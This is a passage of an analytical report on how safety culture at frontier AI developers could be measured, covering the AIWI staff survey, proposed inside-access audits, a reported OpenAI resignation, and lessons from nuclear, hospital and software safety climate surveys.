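The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in the AI industry who want to report risks, developed an anonymous staff survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take part. The core section takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns employees are aware of, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use to disclose them.

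Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI advises people to use their own device and a private network, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. These precautions could reduce self-censorship, but they make it harder to establish that a respondent works at a lab. AIWI partly addresses this by recruiting through "verified entry points", though it does not explain what these are. It also includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory responses afterwards.

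Those checks should keep out most pranksters, but a former employee or a well-informed contractor might still get through. AIWI also cannot know how typical its respondents are. A hospital that uses the SAQ gives the form to everyone in a unit and can calculate the response rate, but AIWI has no staff lists to do this with. People who are angry with their employer may be more likely than contented colleagues to reply to a whistleblowing organisation.

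AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also tells participants that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. AIWI probably means that it keeps nothing that could identify them, but engineers at AI labs are more likely than most people to notice this small inconsistency, and some may abandon the survey.

AIWI will not compare or rank companies, and it tells participants that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. This removes one motive for loyal staff to exaggerate, and probably for disgruntled staff too. But it also means that a regulator could not use the results to identify which lab has a problem, even if many people answered honestly. Because participants do not have to name their employer, the survey also could not produce the unit scores that make the SAQ useful. It is better suited to finding out what commonly stops people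 across the industry from raising concerns, which is close to AIWI's aim. AIWI plans to publish a report and use the findings in its own work.

### Auditors with inside access

An auditor could combine staff accounts with confidential evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. They want auditors to examine whole organisations as well as individual models, because a company's poor decisions or weak security can cause harm even if it never releases the model.

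The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Auditors' access would include staff interviews, governance records and details of how the company trains its models. The amount of access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance.

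The plan classes safety culture, like governance, as slow to change. Auditors would assess both in depth from time to time, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as how a model behaves for customers. Occasional assessment suits habits and values, but the perceptions that a climate survey measures can shift faster, as the research on injuries and later climate scores suggests. A lab that is hiring quickly may also have a different workforce from one audit to the next. A cluster of resignations from safety teams would be a good reason to bring the next assessment forward.

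Interviews have one big advantage over a form: the interviewer can ask for an example and then check it. On the Snorre Alpha oil platform, investigators found failures that the staff survey had missed. If an employee told an auditor that managers always act on test results, the auditor could check the records of the last few releases. But an auditor can interview only so many people, and if managers choose them, they can leave out the critics. An anonymous survey beforehand would show the auditor which teams to visit, and the two methods together would cost little more than the interviews alone.

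Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for other ways of paying auditors, to make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The public would often see only a summary or a redacted report, while the board and executives would receive the full version. For safety culture, that may be a reasonable compromise, since staff might talk more freely if their words were not going to be made public.

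### A resignation at OpenAI

Until audits or surveys of this kind become routine, much of what the public learns about culture inside the labs will come from people who leave. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit the company. He said that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, as Simon (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026) in "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...".

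Robinson's account deserves weight because his job gave him a good view of how OpenAI tests its models and describes the results. But he is one person, and was unhappy enough to leave. Colleagues who stayed may disagree with him, or may agree and have other reasons to stay. OpenAI's reply is about its controls and its pace, and a company can improve both while its staff remain afraid to object. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the staff share Robinson's view without a published measure of what they think.

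## Would a safety climate survey give valid results inside an AI developer?

A survey could show how many of OpenAI's staff share Robinson's view of its culture, but only if the questions suit the work and people answer them honestly. Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety climate survey at an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from nuclear sites, software developers and hospitals. It suggests a developer could get useful results, but would have to write and test its own questions and check the answers against other evidence.

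### Rewriting the questions

Some SAQ items need almost no change. Sexton and colleagues reword them for different parts of a hospital, so that "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes" becomes "In the ORs here, it is difficult to discuss mistakes" for operating rooms. With "team" in place of "ICU", the item would suit an AI lab. Items about patient care are harder to convert. *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2008) lists the items for intensive care, and the table shows how four of them might read at an AI developer.

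| Intensive care item | Possible version for an AI developer | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss errors" | "In this team, it is difficult to discuss errors" | Almost none |
| "Nurse input is well received in this ICU" | "Input from safety testers is well received in this team" | The testers may belong to another team |
| "Hospital management does not knowingly compromise the safety of patients" | "Company management does not knowingly compromise safety" | "Safety" may mean rude answers to one person and a catastrophe to another |
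| "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" | "I would feel safe using our models" | The worst harms may fall on people who never use the models |

The SAQ also has no items about releasing a model or overruling a safety finding, which are probably the decisions that matter most at an AI lab. A developer could easily add some, such as "Managers here wait for serious safety findings to be resolved before a release". It would then have to test whether staff understand the new items as intended and whether those items belong on the same scale as the old ones.

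### How the nuclear industry built its own survey

In 2022 Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decided that existing surveys were not good enough for its industry. It commissioned researchers at the University of Manchester to write one for the 17 organisations that hold the country's nuclear site licences. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, by Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, describes how they wrote it. The survey has 60 items on six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether workers feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge (whether workers question what looks unsafe) and reporting.

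The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 10 experts, then 15 people at eight of the licence holders. They also asked 14 employees and contractors to fill in a draft while thinking aloud. Participants kept saying that their answers depended on which level of leadership they had in mind, so the researchers wrote separate items for senior leaders and line managers. An AI developer would probably need the same split, since an engineer may trust her team lead but not the executives who decide when to release a model.

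The researchers gave a 90-item draft to 952 workers at eight licence holders and cut 22 items because items meant for different dimensions overlapped too much. They cut another eight after surveying 3,480 workers at 15 licence holders. The final version fits the answers acceptably, with a CFI of .92, but the researchers, like the SAQ's developers, made the last cuts and checked the fit on the same data.

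Siegl and colleagues also asked 67 ONR inspectors to rate the safety performance of the organisations they inspected. Organisations with above-average ratings scored significantly higher on all six dimensions of the survey. When the researchers split the organisations into three groups, the top group scored higher than the middle one only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting, so the survey is probably better at identifying weak organisations than at ranking good ones. Inspectors may partly have rated each organisation's reputation, but they did not fill in the survey themselves. The six dimensions also explained 48% of the variation in workers' own ratings of their organisation's safety performance, but this evidence is weaker because of same-source bias.

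Asking AI staff only whether they are afraid to speak up could miss those who stay silent because they expect no one to act. On a scale from 1 to 5, nuclear workers averaged 3.81 for feeling safe to report a concern, but only 3.44 for confidence that anyone would act on it. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) suggests that futility may be the main barrier to reporting. An AI lab could therefore meet the Future of Life Institute's target for fearless reporting even if its staff thought reporting was a waste of time.

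ONR is open to other industries using the survey for non-commercial purposes, but *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) warns that an adapted version may measure inaccurately unless an academic partner tests it properly. Validating a survey across AI developers would also be harder because there are so few of them. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and a correlation across nine companies has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant. Researchers would therefore have to compare teams within companies, which would require the companies' help.

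### Two attempts with technical staff

Software developers have answered a modified safety climate survey. In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) adapted Griffin and Neal's workplace safety scale to ask about privacy. One item reads "Management is sincere in its efforts to ensure end-users data privacy". In 2020 they gave the survey to 156 American developers. They dropped one item, on whether staff meetings often discuss privacy, because it fitted poorly with the rest. The remaining items had a reliability above the customary threshold of .70.

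It is less clear that the scores are closely related to behaviour. Privacy climate had almost no direct link to the privacy practices that developers reported (a coefficient of .02), but it had an indirect link through their attitudes. Developers who reported a better climate had stronger pro-privacy attitudes (.41), and those with stronger attitudes reported more privacy practices (.35). Ayalon and colleagues suggest that they found no direct link partly because their model also included developers' views of European privacy law, which had a strong link to practices. They recruited individuals through an online panel, so the study can't show whether the scale distinguishes one team from another.

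A cybersecurity survey at DNV, a risk management company based in Norway, went less well. Bach and Kaiser (2026), in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, report 6,502 responses to a survey with nine scales, six of them adapted from an established questionnaire. None of the nine scales reached a reliability of .70. The adapted scale on email use had a reliability of only .408, and the scale on social media only .228.

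Bach and Kaiser blame the low figures on the need to keep the survey short. The email scale had nine items in a pilot and six in the final survey. Length is only part of the explanation, because by the standard formula, three more items of similar quality would raise the reliability to only about .51. The scale also mixes knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, and someone can know that a link is dangerous and still click on it.

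DNV's project team, experts and managers decided together which items to cut, while the nuclear researchers used workers' answers to decide. An AI developer would do better to use its workers' answers too, even though that means running an extra survey first. A survey tested this way can still be short. Siegl and colleagues report that the 30-item and 15-item versions of their survey are as valid as the full one, although they give managers less detail to act on.

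### Getting honest answers

Well-tested survey questions are of little use if staff hide what they think. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses why employees might withhold information from outsiders who check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. These reviews also carry a legal risk for the company. If one shows that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, a court may later treat that as evidence of negligence.

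Money is another reason to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and add that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An engineer who owns shares may be unafraid of her manager and still not want to delay a release that would make her and her colleagues richer.

The paper's remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, strong protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover. Anonymity helps protect employees from retaliation, but it doesn't remove their shared financial incentive to answer favourably, because a bad result could lower the share price whoever gave the answers. Limiting who sees the scores may help. A company could give them to its board and an independent auditor, and publish only the questions,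 the response rate and what it changed as a result. AIWI has a similar reason for refusing to rank companies. Lawyers could also run the survey under attorney-client privilege, which in many jurisdictions protects sensitive findings from disclosure in court. That might persuade a company worried about disclosure to ask harder questions, but outsiders would learn very little.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. A company should not base either on survey scores, because managers would then have a reason to coach their staff on how to answer. Publishing the scores or using them in regulation would give managers the same reason. Without threatening anyone, a manager could remind the team before the survey that a poor score might delay its model.

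Answers to questions about specific events are harder to coach than answers to questions about attitudes. Someone asked whether "management supports safety" can give a generous answer without quite lying, which is harder when the question is "In the past three months, did anyone ask you to shorten a safety test to meet a deadline?" Some people will still lie, so an auditor should be suspicious if a team's scores jump while its test records and staff interviews show no improvement.

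### Small teams and missing answers

Many teams at an AI lab are small, so a few missing answers can change the result. Suppose eight people in a team of 12 answer a survey and five of them are positive, giving a score of 62.5%. With answers from all 12, the score would be 42% if the other four were negative and 75% if they were positive. By the Swedish pharmacy study's rule, the team could be in serious need of improvement or close to a strong consensus, even though it meets that study's minimum number of respondents and minimum response rate.

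The best remedy is to get more answers. If 11 of the 12 respond and seven are positive, the true figure is either 58% or 67%. Deilkås and Hofoss got 96% of questionnaires back when they handed them out in staff meetings, but only 50% by post. An AI lab could also set aside time in team meetings, though people may feel less anonymous with their manager in the room, so someone from outside the team should probably run the session.

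Security habits can also lower the response rate. In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) describe DNV's pilot survey in two countries, where 67% of the people invited responded in one but only 30% in the other. In the second country, there was a policy against links in emails, and some staff took the invitation for phishing. AI labs have good reason to teach their staff the same caution, so they should send the survey through an internal system that staff already trust.

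A small team's results can mislead even when everyone responds, so ONR warns managers not to judge individual teams by its industry benchmarks. Its software requires at least 10 responses, which also helps protect anonymity. The team with eight responses would therefore get no score.

The SAQ is useful because it shows differences between units, and hiding small groups' scores can conceal those differences. If six teams of eight people run a lab's tests for dangerous capabilities, a minimum of 10 responses hides every team's score. The lab could pool the six teams, but a good average might then conceal one frightened team. Hiding a score also does not always protect people. Suppose a department of 30 has one team of 22 and another of eight, and everyone answers. If the company reports that 18 people in the department were positive, including 15 in the larger team, anyone can work out that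 only three people in the smaller team were.

One compromise is for an independent body to hold the team scores and show managers only the results for larger groups. It could interview the teams with the worst scores and a few others, so that a visit would not reveal a team's score. Deilkås and Hofoss promised hospital staff only that they would not break down a unit's results by profession. An AI lab could likewise report a team's score without separating researchers from engineers.

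### Checking the scores without accident records

Hospitals can compare their scores with infection rates, although the link is often weak. AI developers have few agreed incident counts that would allow a fair comparison between companies, and the most feared harms are rare or have never happened. The nuclear researchers had a similar problem when they looked for safety records to compare across sites. Accidents were too rare, and other counts depended on each site's reporting habits and its relationship with the regulator, so the researchers used inspectors' ratings instead. AI auditors with enough access and experience could give similar ratings, ideally before seeing the survey results.

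Near misses are more common than disasters. An example at an AI lab would be a tester noticing, just before a release, that someone had switched off a safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them and use the reports to improve their tests and policies. Brundage and colleagues also describe near misses as early warnings of failures that end in serious harm. Labs can learn a lot from near-miss reports, but these reports, like hospitals' incident reports, are a poor measure of safety.

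A developer could partly solve this by using automated monitoring to find problems independently of staff reports. Suppose the software finds 40 problems in each of two departments, and staff had already reported 30 of them in one department but only 10 in the other. The first department reports a larger share of its problems, which a simple count of reports would not reveal. If its climate score were also higher, that would be some evidence that the survey works. Monitoring also misses some problems, so the comparison is fair only if the software detects problems equally well in both departments.

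Drills are another way to check a survey against what staff do. DNV sends its staff fake phishing emails, and it chose the two countries for its pilot survey because one had generally done better in these tests. The survey found broadly similar cybersecurity cultures in both. Two countries are far too few to show that the survey failed, and the low response in one of them weakens the comparison further. An AI lab could use the same method with many more teams, for instance by planting a suspicious test result and seeing who questions it.

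### What a good score would mean

Even a well-tested survey, answered honestly, records only what staff believe, and they may all be wrong about the risk. The crew of the Snorre Alpha platform appears to have been wrong in this way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine learning. Developers built a model to identify patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias, and a climate survey might well have given them a high score, because their mistake was technical and they had not noticed it.

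People outside the team are more likely to catch such a mistake, and a survey can help them a little by asking about facts as well as attitudes. If a lab asks its staff which test results would stop a release and gets five different answers, it has found a problem that an attitude item such as "I feel able to raise concerns" would have missed.

Sexton and colleagues invited everyone who influenced a unit's working environment or was influenced by it to take the survey. At AI developers, that description now arguably includes AI agents, which do much of the work. A staff survey leaves them out, and if an agent did fill in the form, nobody would know how to interpret its answers. A team of five people might speak up freely and score very well while hundreds of agents produced code that nobody on the team had time to check. The survey should therefore ask staff whether they have the time and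 authority to check agents' work and stop it, and the company should compare the answers with its logs.

Kroll and colleagues object more broadly to treating safety culture as something a company can install, arguing that its elements are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". A culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but the objection matters only if the organisation will accept a short-term loss because of it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, and NASA launched anyway. A manager who raised a team's speaking-up score from 60% to 80% could not infer that the risk of an accident had fallen by any particular amount.

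This is a good argument against using a survey score as a safety guarantee or a condition for releasing a model, but a much weaker one against running surveys. Kroll and colleagues themselves want organisations to pay attention to weak signs of accumulating risk, and a survey is one way to collect them. ONR recommends using the scores to decide where to look, then finding out the reasons through interviews, focus groups, observation and documents. Carroll, in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, likewise treats culture surveys at nuclear plants as an opportunity for inquiry and change.

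DNV followed its pilot survey with 30 interviews. Staff usually took security concerns to their line manager, but it was often unclear what happened next. An AI lab that found the same thing could start by telling people what it had done about their reports.
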